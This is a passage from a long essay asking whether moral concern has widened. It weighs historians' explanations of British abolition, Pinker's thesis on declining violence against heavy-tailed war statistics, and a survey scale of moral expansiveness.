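3. We know a method of stopping it, meaning a chain of steps that begins with something we do and ends with the stranger's relief.
4. The method is so familiar, easy and reliable that failing to use it would be a departure from our ordinary conduct.

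Christians had met the first condition for many centuries without attacking slavery. Haskell argued that long-distance markets helped people to meet the other three. A merchant who sells on credit across an ocean depends on promises, and in the eighteenth century English courts became more willing to enforce them. People who kept their word did better in the market, and many who didn't were ruined. Someone who has promised to deliver goods in eighteen months must also think ahead about storms, prices and other people's mistakes, so trade gave people practice in tracing the remote consequences of what they did. They then carried the habit outside business. A shopkeeper who could trace a barrel of sugar from Jamaica to his counter could also trace his customers' money back to Jamaica, and from there to the raids in Africa that supplied the plantations with slaves. If he then learned of something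 he could do about slavery, he began to see it as something he was allowing to happen, rather than as a disaster beyond his control, like an earthquake.

Boston Review's summary of Haskell's theory puts more emphasis on sympathy, which buyers and sellers learn as they come to know one another. That version couldn't easily extend to the enslaved, who were not among the buyers and sellers. Haskell's point about methods can, because it requires neither a stake in the strangers' welfare nor acquaintance with them. It therefore covers the people to whom Wright's theory applies least well. It also fits the Quakers, who included many successful merchants and bankers with a reputation for keeping their word.

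Slave traders are a difficulty for this argument, because they had as much practice as anyone in making long-distance promises. In 1781 the crew of the Liverpool ship *Zong* threw more than 130 Africans overboard, and the owners claimed £30 for each of them on their insurance. A jury at first agreed that the insurers should pay. These men could foresee remote consequences, but they applied that foresight to the price of a cargo.

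### Davis and Ashworth reply

Haskell was arguing with the historian David Brion Davis, whose *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975) linked abolition to the needs of a rising class of employers. *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism* (Sinha, 2019) explains that Davis thought antislavery ideas indirectly made wage labour and early capitalism seem legitimate. Davis believed abolitionists did this unintentionally. If labour was unjust because of the whip and the auction block, then a mill worker on a fourteen-hour shift counted as free. *Adam Rothman's Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar* (Pinkard, 2014) reports Haskell's objection that the theory depended on self-deception and failed to explain why abolitionism arose so suddenly.

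In his 1987 reply, Davis distinguished the origins of antislavery feeling from the conditions in which powerful people came to accept it. Quakers and evangelicals could have reached their views for wholly religious reasons. The interests of employers help to explain why a governing class that had ignored such views for generations now found them respectable. This is a better argument than the one Haskell attacked. Haskell's theory also leaves open why people who could trace suffering to Jamaica often failed to notice it in Lancashire, where the chain of causes was much shorter, and Davis's argument helps to answer that question.

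John Ashworth, a historian of the United States, thought that Haskell had picked the wrong feature of capitalism. Markets are ancient, and American cotton planters sold on credit across the Atlantic without turning against slavery. Ashworth thought the important change was the spread of wage labour. As more people sold their work by the day, respectable opinion came to treat the family, the home and the individual conscience as things that must stay out of the market, and slavery put all three up for sale. His account explains a good deal about the northern United States between 1830 and 1860, but less about the Quakers of Pennsylvania, who began disciplining members for buying and selling slaves in the 1750s, when the colony had hardly any factories.

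### The Dutch

The Netherlands offers a test of Haskell's theory outside Britain. By 1611 Amsterdam had a public bank and a purpose-built exchange, and its merchants had been trading on credit across oceans for well over a century before the London committee met. If that experience made people abolitionists, the movement should have started there, but hardly any movement appeared. Drescher compared its near absence to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story.

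*'Shrewd Sirens of Humanity'* follows the Dutch debates. In 1789, while the British Parliament was receiving petitions against the slave trade, the States of Holland were discussing how to revive their own, and declared that the colonies needed slaves to work them. The Dutch king banned the trade in 1814 because Britain made this a condition of returning colonies it had seized. A small, elite abolitionist movement formed only in the late 1840s. The government freed the slaves in its West Indian colonies in 1863, then forced them to work for ten more years.

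The Dutch knew what slavery involved. Publishers in the Netherlands quickly translated British and French antislavery books, and one advertised his translation by saying that all Europe was discussing abolition. When the Dutch National Assembly debated the subject in 1797, almost everyone who opposed putting abolition in the constitution said he favoured ending slavery eventually. Pieter Vreede, the radical who had proposed the measure, complained of opponents who "trumpet the humanity of their hearts" while drowning the slaves' hopes in political and commercial objections.

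The Dutch had the commerce, a fair amount of exposure and the right opinions, yet did almost nothing against slavery. Haskell can answer that markets were necessary but not sufficient. That would help explain why ancient Rome had no abolitionist movement, but not why Britain's was so much larger than the Dutch one. One Dutch historian, Piet Emmer, thinks the Dutch slave trade had shrunk so far by 1814 that there was nothing left to defend. If he is right, the comparison also counts against Williams, because the Dutch gave up a declining trade quietly, while the mass movement arose in Britain, where the trade was flourishing.

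### Petitions, a print, a book and a boycott

Thomas Clarkson, who did the most to build the British abolition movement, came to it through a Latin essay competition. He entered in 1785, as a student at Cambridge, and the question was whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He got much of his information from a book by Anthony Benezet, a Quaker schoolteacher in Philadelphia. Clarkson won the prize, and on the ride to London he got off his horse and sat down by the road, thinking that if the essay was true, "it was time some person should see these calamities to their end." This is close to the process Singer describes, in which someone begins an argument for another purpose and follows it further than he meant to go. Kaufmann and Pape hold that American activists had only the slightest influence on British abolitionists, which seems hard to reconcile with Benezet's influence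 on Clarkson.

The committee gave people who shared Clarkson's feelings a way to act on them. In 1788 Parliament received about 100 petitions against the slave trade, including one from Manchester with more than 10,000 signatures. In 1792 it received 519, with about 390,000 signatures. Great Britain then had some ten million people, and most of those who signed could not vote. In 1833 Parliament received more than 5,000 petitions with over a million signatures, including one signed only by women that carried about 187,000 names. Drescher (1986), in *Capitalism and antislavery*, calls this the first time in history that people who were not slaves, including working men and women, played a decisive part in ending slavery.

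Late in 1788 campaigners in Plymouth published a plan of the Liverpool slave ship *Brooks*, showing rows of tiny figures packed side by side below deck. The London committee issued its own version and soon circulated more than 7,000 copies. The best-known version shows 454 people, the number a new law allowed the ship to carry. The ship had carried 609 on an earlier voyage. Clarkson wrote that the print made "an instantaneous impression of horror upon all who saw it", though many of them may have learned nothing new from it. Brown thinks the campaign's task was to make people see what everybody knew and didn't want to think about, which suggests that how people are exposed to something matters as much as the information they get.

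In 1789 Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom in 1766, published his autobiography. He wrote that slavers had kidnapped him as a child in what is now Nigeria. The book went through nine editions in five years. He toured to promote it and, by his own count, sold 1,900 copies in Ireland in under nine months. His readers learned about slavery and also heard an African reasoning, joking and complaining, which made it harder to think of enslaved people as cargo.

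The sugar boycott is the best evidence for Haskell's argument. In 1791, after the House of Commons had rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88, William Fox published a pamphlet urging people to give up West Indian sugar. He calculated that a family which used five pounds a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by abstaining for 21 months. Clarkson estimated that some 300,000 people joined the boycott. Fox's arithmetic was crude, but it met Haskell's conditions by tracing a chain of causes from a family's sugar to Africa and showing an easy step that anyone could take immediately.

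The campaign succeeded slowly. After the petitions of 1792, the Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, the Lords stalled, and war with France made reform look dangerous. Earthbound Report (2018) credits the movement with pioneering the campaign newsletter, the fundraising appeal and the book tour, and counts 51 years from the first committee to final emancipation. The campaign's methods therefore explain the strength of public feeling better than the votes in Parliament.

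### What the campaigners wanted

Kaufmann and Pape believe that concern for Africans was not the main motive of most campaigners. The movement drew its core support from Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England. The three largest Dissenting groups made up about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807 and 6 per cent by the mid-1830s. Many Dissenters saw slavery, the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of the same corruption, for which God would punish England. They succeeded partly through luck, because the main parties were so evenly matched that a small, determined group could decide the outcome. In 1832 Dissenters gave the Whig party its margin of victory and could demand emancipation in return. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that a society will hardly ever make large sacrifices purely to benefit foreigners, and will make them only as part of an effort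 to reform itself.

Brown agrees that the motives were mixed. He thinks that all the abolitionists except Benezet had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much, and that this doesn't make them insincere. Clarkson, for example, hoped to make his name.

These findings weaken the claim that universal benevolence ended the slave trade more than they weaken the claim that moral concern widened. A person who fears God's punishment for enslaving Africans must already believe that enslaving them is wrong, and before 1780 very few Britons had feared that punishment enough to act. But the campaigners' concern was limited. Brown observes that none of them really asked enslaved people what they wanted, that nearly all expected the freed to go on working much as before, and that almost every European believed in African inferiority. Even the movement's emblem, which bore the words "Am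 I Not a Man and a Brother?", showed the enslaved man in chains and on his knees.

### People who freed themselves

In August 1791 enslaved people rose in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that is now Haiti, then the richest slave colony in the Americas. By 1793 French officials there needed the rebels' help against Spain and Britain, so they declared slavery abolished. The government in Paris extended this to all French colonies in 1794. *'Shrewd Sirens of Humanity'* calls the revolution the decisive factor in that first full abolition. Napoleon restored slavery elsewhere in the French empire in 1802, but the army he sent to Saint-Domingue lost, and Haiti became independent in 1804.

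The revolution in Saint-Domingue is no example of widening concern among slaveholders, because the planters there had not come to care about the people they owned. For this reason Brown, and MacAskill after him, concentrate on Britain. Brown wrote that the causes of slave resistance "do not seem particularly mysterious", whereas he found it surprising that people who benefited from slavery attacked it. Focusing on Britain is reasonable, but resistance also affected what the British did. The rising at first helped the planters, because it frightened the British ruling class and persuaded William Wilberforce, the abolitionists' leader in Parliament, to stop pressing his bill for a time. New Left Review notes that after 1804 Haiti became Britain's ally in practice against France, which made abolition look less like an invitation to revolt.

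At Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work, and the strike became a rebellion. Many had heard a rumour that the king had already freed them, evidently a distorted version of news about the British campaign. The authorities executed more than 300 people. According to MacAskill, the rebellion drew attention to colonial slavery and helped convince MPs that slavery endangered the colonies. Some MPs may have voted for emancipation out of fear rather than sympathy.

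Sinha faults Davis for neglecting Black abolitionists, whose writings she considers crucial to the movement. Ottobah Cugoano, who had been a slave in Grenada, published a book in London in 1787 that called for the abolition of slavery itself and for warships to stop the trade off West Africa. The committee asked only for an end to the trade, but Britain later adopted both of Cugoano's demands. Because he had been enslaved himself, his concern for the enslaved was not concern for distant strangers.

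Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, accuses MacAskill of crediting the end of slavery to moral change rather than to revolution, war or payments to slaveholders. He points out that MacAskill's book dwells on Benjamin Lay, an eccentric Quaker who denounced slave-owning in the early eighteenth century, but never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Saint-Domingue, or Abraham Lincoln. The criticism has force, because the American Civil War freed about four million people, roughly five times as many as the British Act. Moral argument helped cause that war, but it had not persuaded the slaveholders.

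### Could it have failed?

Brown argues that the British abolition movement might easily never have arisen. During the American Revolution, Americans blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, which Brown takes to mean that both had guilty consciences. Defeat then led Britons to ask what their empire was for, and opposing the slave trade became a way for individuals, churches and the nation to show their virtue, the "moral capital" of his title. He thinks that without the war, no British government would have dared to regulate slaveholding. The American colonists had rebelled over a law that lowered the duty on tea, and the planters' lobby would have been much larger in an undivided empire. He told 80,000 Hours that a movement was unlikely to appear at all, but that once one existed, some law against the trade or slavery became far more likely.

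MacAskill cares about this because he wants people to give weight to future generations and hopes that a small group can again change what a society values. He asks whether abolition was like electricity, which people would have adopted sooner or later wherever they discovered it, or like the necktie, which became nearly universal but might easily not have. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses the circumstances of the moment, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists. MacAskill thinks emancipation was as uncertain as the ban on the slave trade. The historian Michael Taylor told him that nothing about it was inevitable, and in 1824 the campaign's leader in Parliament, Thomas Fowell Buxton, would reportedly have been content to see slavery gone within seventy years. Saudi Arabia didn't abolish slavery until 1962. MacAskill says that both views have merit. He denies that abolition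 was bound to happen, but doesn't conclude that it was a fluke.

The historian David Eltis takes the other view, that liberal ideas in north-western Europe made abolition very likely. Once people believed that everyone had a right not to be coerced, they had to oppose slavery to be consistent, much as Singer's argument would suggest. Several facts support this. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, seven years before the London committee met, and Denmark decided to phase out its slave trade fifteen years before Britain banned its own. Rulers also freed serfs without British naval pressure, in Denmark in 1788, Prussia in 1807 and Russia in 1861. But the serfs were mostly the rulers' own subjects and co-religionists, and Tsar Alexander II told the Russian nobility that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. The end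 of serfdom is therefore better evidence that forced labour was in general decline than that moral concern was reaching strangers.

MacAskill replies that people can live with inconsistency for a very long time. American prisons were still working convicts on a former plantation model in the twentieth century, under a constitution that had abolished slavery except as a punishment for crime. Brown has answers to other versions of the argument:

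- *Machines would have replaced slaves.* Brown says that slaveholders never wanted slaves only for field work. They also used them as domestic servants, soldiers, officials and victims of sexual exploitation.
- *Richer and better educated societies come to value freedom.* The richest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, as Rome had been.
- *People were becoming more squeamish about cruelty.* Brown agrees, but thinks that the campaign was partly a cause of this. The turn against flogging in the Royal Navy, for example, owed something to the campaign against flogging on plantations.
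- *Christianity was bound to reject slavery in the end.* Christians created slavery in the Americas, and for 1,500 years theologians defended it.

Brown's replies show that none of these trends had to end slavery, but not that slavery had a good chance of surviving all of them together. He also told Asterisk, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force. Saint-Domingue seems to be an exception.

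### What one case can settle

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because a movement can be unlikely to start in any given decade and still be very likely to start eventually. Suppose each generation of 25 years has a fixed probability *h* of producing a movement strong enough to end slavery. The probability of at least one such movement in two centuries, or eight generations, is 1 − (1 − *h*)⁸, which is about 15 per cent if *h* is 2 per cent and about 83 per cent if *h* is 20 per cent. In both cases the movement of 1787 was unlikely to start when it did, so Brown's evidence about the 1780s is not enough on its own to show which value of *h* is closer to the truth.

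Brown can point out that *h* must have been close to zero for most of history, since slavery had existed for thousands of years without provoking such a movement. To support MacAskill's stronger suggestion that slavery might still be legal today, he would also have to show that *h* would have stayed low as presses, cities and electorates grew. The southern United States is some evidence for this. In 1860 it had newspapers, elections, evangelical churches and a booming export trade, and it held more people in slavery than ever before. But it was defending slavery against a movement that already existed, so it isn't evidence of how slavery would have fared without one.

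Eltis would need to find antislavery movements that began independently of one another, but the obvious candidates did not. Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the French society after visiting London and meeting Clarkson. The Pennsylvania law owed much to Quakers who corresponded constantly with Quakers in London. People, letters and books spread abolitionism so effectively that we cannot tell how often it would have arisen separately.

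The British case is also weak evidence about which cause mattered most, because long-distance trade, a cheap press, a growing middle class, religious dissent, the right to petition and defeat in America all came together within a few decades. The Dutch comparison shows that commerce and translated books were not enough, but the two countries differed in so many other ways that it can't show which of them mattered. Haskell's claim that markets train people to feel responsible for distant harm could be true of most merchants and still explain little about why Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807.

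## Long-run records of violence, law and language

The British campaign against slavery is only one case and can't show a trend. If moral concern has widened in general, many kinds of cruelty should have become rarer in many countries. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that they have. In *A History of Violence* (2011), a lecture on the book, he described six declines. Early states suppressed raiding and feuding. Murder became rarer in Europe after the Middle Ages. From the eighteenth century, governments gave up torture, gruesome executions and slavery. The great powers stopped fighting one another after the Korean War, and civil wars and genocides killed fewer people after the Cold War. Finally, he thought, violence against racial minorities, women, children, gay people and animals had become much less accepted.

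### How the series are made

The longest continuous series is for murder. The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected every estimate he could find for England from about 1200, mostly from coroners' and court records, and did the same for other European countries. Rates in these countries fell from between ten and 100 killings a year per 100,000 people to about one. Pinker estimates that an Englishman today is about fifty times less likely to be murdered than his medieval ancestor.

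The highest English figure, about 100 killings per 100,000 people a year, comes from medieval Oxford. A coroner's roll may give the number of killings, but historians have to estimate the number of inhabitants. Six killings a year would be a rate of 100 in a town of 6,000 people and 67 in a town of 9,000. Errors of that size must be common, but they couldn't produce a fifty-fold fall. Better medicine can't explain most of the fall either. Pinker points out in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature* that much of it came before the late nineteenth century, when doctors killed about as many patients as they saved.

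Pinker's figures for prehistory are much less reliable. In 20 archaeological samples, an average of about 15 per cent of people had died violently, against roughly 3 per cent in the twentieth century, counting deaths from genocides and man-made famines. But nobody has a random sample of prehistoric skeletons. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that some sites on Pinker's list were duplicates, that others had a single violent death, and that the list favoured sites with many violent deaths.

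Laws are easier to date than deaths, but the choice of starting point matters. Pinker notes that England had 222 capital offences in the eighteenth century and only four by 1861. It had about 50 in 1688, however, so Parliament was adding capital offences during much of the Enlightenment. The end of judicial torture, which most major European states abolished in the eighteenth century or soon after, also has an explanation other than growing moral concern. The legal historian John Langbein pointed out that continental courts had needed a confession or two eyewitnesses to convict someone of a capital crime, so they tortured suspects to get confessions. Once judges could send people to the galleys or the workhouse on weaker evidence, they needed torture less. Langbein thought this had happened well before Voltaire and other reformers attacked the practice.

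Our World in Data's *Deaths in state-based conflicts by region* (2026) covers war deaths since 1946 by combining data from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) up to 1988 with data from Uppsala University for later years. Both datasets rely on news reports and academic research. They count soldiers and civilians killed in the fighting in any conflict that involves a state and kills at least 25 people in a year, but exclude deaths from hunger or disease caused by war. Estimates for earlier centuries are much rougher. The political scientist Peter Brecke compiled a catalogue of conflicts going back to 1400, but Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) describes it as incomplete for the distant past and outside Europe.

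### Pinker's causes

Pinker thinks that human nature has stayed the same but that historical conditions have increasingly favoured self-control, empathy and reason over the motives for violence. He credits four developments: stronger states, commerce, cosmopolitan mixing and reasoning. States deter attackers and make private revenge unnecessary. His argument about commerce is close to Wright's. He doubted that the United States would go to war with China, because "they make all our stuff".

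Pinker divides Singer's argument between the other two causes. Singer had explained the expanding circle mainly by reasoning. Pinker uses the phrase for the range of people who receive our empathy, and he credits its growth to history, fiction, journalism and travel, which lead people to see things from someone else's point of view. The historian Lynn Hunt has made a similar argument about novels. Pinker treats Singer's escalator of reason as a separate cause. As literacy, education and public debate spread, he argues, people think more abstractly and find it harder to privilege their own interests. He cites the rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade during the twentieth century, mostly in abstract reasoning. But that rise began around 1900, so scores were rising during the two world wars as well as the peace that followed.

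Pinker argues from the order of events that reading mattered more than wealth. Printers had become about 25 times more efficient by 1700, and most men in England could read by the eighteenth century, when many of the humanitarian reforms began. Incomes, he says, hardly grew until the nineteenth century. That would count against Buchanan and Powell's view that inclusive morality is a luxury good. But economic historians disagree about incomes. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues (2015) estimated that English income per head rose substantially between the mid-seventeenth century and 1800, which would make wealth a plausible cause again.

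The evidence that commerce prevents war has also weakened. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examined a study that had linked trade and alliances to fewer military disputes. When the outcome was war instead of disputes, the same kind of model showed no effect of trade or alliances. But wars are so rare that a modest effect would be hard to detect.

### Could the long peace be luck?

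In the 1850s the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that war was plainly declining, since his country had been at peace for nearly forty years before the latest hostilities. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, quotes him as a warning against seeing a trend in the decades since 1945. Quiet periods are poor evidence about war because of how war deaths are distributed.

Adult heights cluster around an average, so measuring a few hundred people gives a good idea of the rest. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines a US population with the same average height as now, but with heights distributed the way he finds wars to be. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Measuring one such giant after many tiny people would overturn any estimate of the average. Statisticians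 call a distribution like this heavy-tailed.

Clauset, a computer scientist, fitted such a distribution to the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Among those with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance that a war kills at least *x* people is roughly proportional to *x*^(−0.53). A war ten times as deadly is therefore only about 3.4 times as rare. The formula gives these figures for the 51 wars above the threshold:

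| Battle deaths | Share of the 51 wars at least this deadly | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 7,061 | 100% | 51 |
| 70,610 | 30% | 15 |
| 706,100 | 9% | 4 |
| 7,061,000 | 3% | 1 |

Most war deaths come from a few wars, and it is normal for decades to pass without one of them. Clauset estimates that a war as deadly as the Second World War occurs about once every 161 years. If that risk had never changed, the chance of no such war in the 80 years after 1945 would be e^(−80/161), or about 61 per cent.

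Clauset's main test, first published in 2018, uses the deadliest quarter of the wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He simulated alternative histories by keeping the dates on which wars began and drawing the size of each at random from the whole record. In about 62 per cent of them, some period of at least 64 years had no more than five large wars. He estimated that the postwar pattern would have to last about a hundred years beyond 2003 to count as a change by the usual statistical standard. Even with no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less.

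This result is compatible with a real decline in large wars. They may have become half as frequent after 1940, but they are so rare that Clauset's test couldn't confirm the change until about 2100. He concludes only that a dramatic change is unlikely. He also suggests that peace among the European powers may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) reaches a similar result from 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied enormously, so seventy years without one is weak evidence of a decline. The paper also shows how uncertain the older death tolls are. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million, and the fall in the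 Chinese census that historians long relied on may partly reflect a shortage of tax collectors. Cirillo and Taleb say in one place that their data refute the claim that the world has become more peaceful, but in another they say, more accurately, that the data neither support nor contradict it.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how often states fight separately from how deadly their wars are. He measured frequency as the number of times states used force relative to the number of pairs of states in a position to fight each other. By that measure the Cold War was not especially peaceful, and the rate fell clearly only when it ended. He found no downward trend in battle deaths relative to the populations of the countries at war. He attributed changes in the frequency of conflict largely to international orders, such as the American-led alliances after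 1945. States within an order tend to keep the peace with one another, but rival orders come into conflict. If he is right, peace among allies can grow alongside hostility to everyone else.

Other researchers do find a change, and *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) mentions several analyses that place it around 1950 or 1965. Much depends on whether researchers divide deaths by world population, as Pinker does. Clauset objects that this assumes a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Pinker replies that using absolute numbers has absurd results, since halving the population while leaving the murder rate alone would then be better than cutting the rate by a third. Both have a point, because they are asking different questions. Deaths per head measure the danger to a person born in a given century, but not whether governments have become less likely to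 start a catastrophic war.

Even per head, violence has fallen less over the long run than Pinker's murder graph suggests. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, concluded that mass atrocities had offset much, though probably not all, of the fall in everyday violence. Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities* puts the death rate from the two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao at about 50 people per 100,000 a year, averaged over the whole twentieth century. That is as high as the highest national murder rates today, and enough to cancel out the fall in European homicide from the Middle Ages to the Enlightenment.

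### The historians' case

Philip Dwyer and Mark Micale collected historians' objections to Pinker in *The Darker Angels of Our Nature* (2021). The medievalist Sara Butler doubted that anyone could derive reliable murder rates from medieval legal records, which clerks kept for other purposes. Joanna Bourke questioned Pinker's use of crime figures to show a decline in rape, which many victims never report. Caroline Elkins described how Britain used violence systematically in its twentieth-century empire while its rulers professed liberal principles at home.

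Pinker had already answered the complaint about empire, which Elizabeth Kolbert made in *The New Yorker* in 2011. His list of history's 21 worst atrocities includes several colonial ones, among them the killing of Native Americans, the transatlantic slave trade and Leopold's rule in the Congo. He also complains that people who call the twentieth century the most violent in history never give numbers for any other century. That is a fair reply to anyone who disputes a rate by describing terrible events, but it doesn't fully answer Elkins's point, which is more damaging to a claim about moral concern. If governments became gentler to their own citizens while killing subjects overseas, the decline at home shows little about how far their concern reached. Pinker recognises this as a puzzle, and asks how the moral sense can be so compartmentalised that liberal democracies practised slavery and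 colonial oppression.

### The record since 2011

In his 2011 lecture, Pinker said that one could almost say the world was putting an end to war. The yearly release of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, *UCDP* (2026), counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023 and also a record. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people, at least 94,700 of them in Russia's war in Ukraine. About 76,500 people died in deliberate attacks on civilians, the most since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, largely because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, estimates that conflicts involving a state killed about 153,000 people that year. She adds that more people died in battle in the past five years than in the previous twenty.

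| Year | Battle deaths per 100,000 people worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1953 | 23 |
| Late 1950s | about 2 |
| Late 1960s | about 10 |
| 2005 | about 0.3 |
| 2016 | about 1.2 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 |

The figures for 1953 to the 1960s and for 2016 come from HumanProgress' *Battle death rate is declining*, and the one for 2005 comes from a talk by Pinker. The 2025 figure divides Rustad's 153,000 deaths by a world population of about 8.2 billion. The rate in 2025 was about six times that of 2005 but only a twelfth of the peak during the Korean War, so whether the death rate appears to have risen or fallen depends on the starting year.

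The war in Ukraine doesn't settle the statistical argument. At the pace of 1940–2003, we would expect between one and two large wars between states in the 22 years from 2004 to 2025, and at the earlier pace three or four. Ukraine is one clear case, which fits the more peaceful pace slightly better. The war is a bigger problem for the theory that commerce prevents war, since Russia invaded while the European Union was its largest trading partner.

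In *Steven Pinker*, a *Financial Times* interview (Mance, 2022), Pinker says that Russia's invasion of Ukraine "changed the data". He admits he had thought that conquest had ended, like human sacrifice and slave auctions, but he calls Putin an anachronism and says the forces that reduced war are still operating. Elsewhere he insists that he describes a past decline and doesn't predict the future, so a single war doesn't refute him. But his explanation implies that war should stay rare while trade, literacy and democracy remain widespread. He restated his general case this February with Marian Tupy, the founder of HumanProgress, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Pinker and Tupy tout worldwide progress, espouse an objective morality* (2026).

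### Why less violence is weak evidence of wider concern

Even if Pinker is right about every series, the decline in violence is weaker evidence of wider moral concern than it seems, because people can stop killing each other for other reasons. Pinker himself gives the best example. He says early rulers suppressed raiding among their subjects for the same reason that a farmer stops his cattle from killing one another. The subjects were safer, but like the ox in the first section, they might have had no moral standing in their protector's eyes.

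Murder rates mostly reflect how people treat those who live near them. They may fall because people have better manners, fear the police more or have less violent neighbours, and none of these requires any concern for people in distant countries. Deaths in war bear a little more directly on whether moral concern has widened. But Pinker notes that modern commanders value their own soldiers' lives far more than their predecessors did. That alone would reduce battle deaths, even if each side gave no weight to the lives of the other's soldiers.

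Figures for violence also leave out harm that people allow. They don't capture indifference to a famine abroad, though aid budgets might. Concern can also widen while violence is rising. The word "genocide" dates from 1944, during the deadliest war in history, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights followed four years later. Pinker says that genocide is ancient, but that people came to see it as something to deny instead of boast about only in the twentieth century. That change is better evidence about the history of moral concern than a fall in the number of victims.

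In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer defends the view that social change tends towards moral improvement, but he treats the expanding circle as only one kind of improvement, and often a by-product of others. A society could become much less violent, and so better, without widening its circle of moral concern.

### Slavery, votes and treaties

Laws show more directly whom a society has decided to protect. Pinker's graph of countries that have abolished slavery eventually includes every country in the world, the last being Mauritania in 1980. His other legal series show fewer countries with laws that discriminate against ethnic minorities, and more that have decriminalised homosexuality. No government now openly defends the ownership of human beings, a great change since 1787. But the legal researchers Katarina Schwarz and Jean Allain found in 2020 that almost half the world's countries had no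 criminal law against slavery itself. Mauritania made slaveholding a crime only in 2007. A country can be counted on Pinker's graph because it no longer recognises a right to own people, even if it does little for those who are still enslaved.

The right to vote spread just as widely. New Zealand gave women the vote in national elections in 1893, and Switzerland did so in 1971. Today almost every country that holds elections lets adult citizens of both sexes vote. Some of these elections offer no real choice, so a count of countries overstates how much power people have gained. Suffrage is also better evidence that moral concern deepened than that it widened, since the women who gained the vote already had moral standing. Nearly all countries still reserve national votes for citizens, so the spread of suffrage can't show much about concern for foreigners.

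Human rights treaties apply to everyone a government controls, whether citizens or not. More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, and a similar number have joined the 1984 convention against torture. But the legal scholar Oona Hathaway (2002) compared 166 countries and found that those that ratified human rights treaties often behaved no better than those that didn't, and sometimes worse. Beth Simmons (2009) found that treaties do help in countries that are partly democratic or becoming so, where citizens can use them in court and in protests.

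Researchers measure repression from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Christopher Fariss (2014) argued that these organisations had come to look harder for abuses and to condemn acts they once passed over, so a government that behaved the same in 1980 and 2010 would seem to have become more repressive. When he allowed for the stricter standard, he found that respect for people's physical safety had improved. The stricter standard may itself be a sign of wider concern, at least among the people who write the reports.

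### Two centuries of printed text

Researchers have also looked for attitudes in old books. A program assigns a list of numbers to each word in a huge collection of text, so that words that tend to appear in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", get similar lists. Researchers can then measure which descriptions were closest to a social group's name in each decade.

Tessa Charlesworth, Aylin Caliskan and Mahzarin Banaji (2022) tracked the words most closely associated with 14 groups, including Black, Irish, rich and poor people, using 850 billion words from English-language books published between 1800 and 1999. At least half of the words associated with a group changed from one decade to the next, but the average pleasantness of those words stayed much the same.

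If moral concern had widened steadily, one might expect kinder descriptions of the groups that gained from it. The result is therefore some evidence against a gradual widening, but esteem and moral standing are different. A Victorian could think the poor lazy and still want to abolish the workhouse. The collection is also an imperfect record of opinion, because a little-read book counts as much as a best-seller. It leaves out people who never published, and scientific works make up a growing share of it in the twentieth century.

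Nikhil Garg and colleagues (2018) used the same technique on American texts and found larger changes for some groups. In 1910 the adjectives closest to Asian names included "barbaric" and "monstrous", and by 1990 they included "passive" and "sensitive". Garg's team linked the shift to Asian immigration into the United States, which would fit an explanation based on exposure. The shift would also fit Buchanan and Powell's theory, since a writer who calls people passive instead of monstrous has stopped describing them as a threat but may still not care what happens to them.

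## Surveys of who people care about

Old books give limited evidence of moral concern, but researchers can also question living people. They have mostly asked people to sort beings into rings of moral concern, or to divide money between someone close to them and someone distant.

### Thirty beings in four rings

*Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced a scale that many later researchers have used. Respondents place each of 30 beings and things within a set of concentric circles or outside them. One item is "foreign citizen", and others include a co-worker, a refugee, a murderer, a bee and a coral reef. The inner circle, worth 3 points, is for those whose welfare respondents feel obliged to ensure. The outer circle, worth 2, is for those who deserve moderate concern, and the fringes, worth 1, are for those who deserve a little concern but no effort. Anything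 outside the boundary scores 0, so totals run from 0 to 90.

In the first study, 117 Americans whom the researchers recruited online averaged 44. The items fall into groups of three, which gives each group a maximum of 9:

| Group of items | Average score out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Relative, close friend, partner | 8.9 |
| Fellow citizen, neighbour, co-worker | 6.4 |
| President, soldier, charity worker | 5.4 |
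| Gay person, mentally disabled person, refugee | 5.4 |
| Foreigner, political opponent, person of another religion | 4.5 |
| Chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.9 |
| Coral reef, old forest, Grand Canyon | 3.5 |
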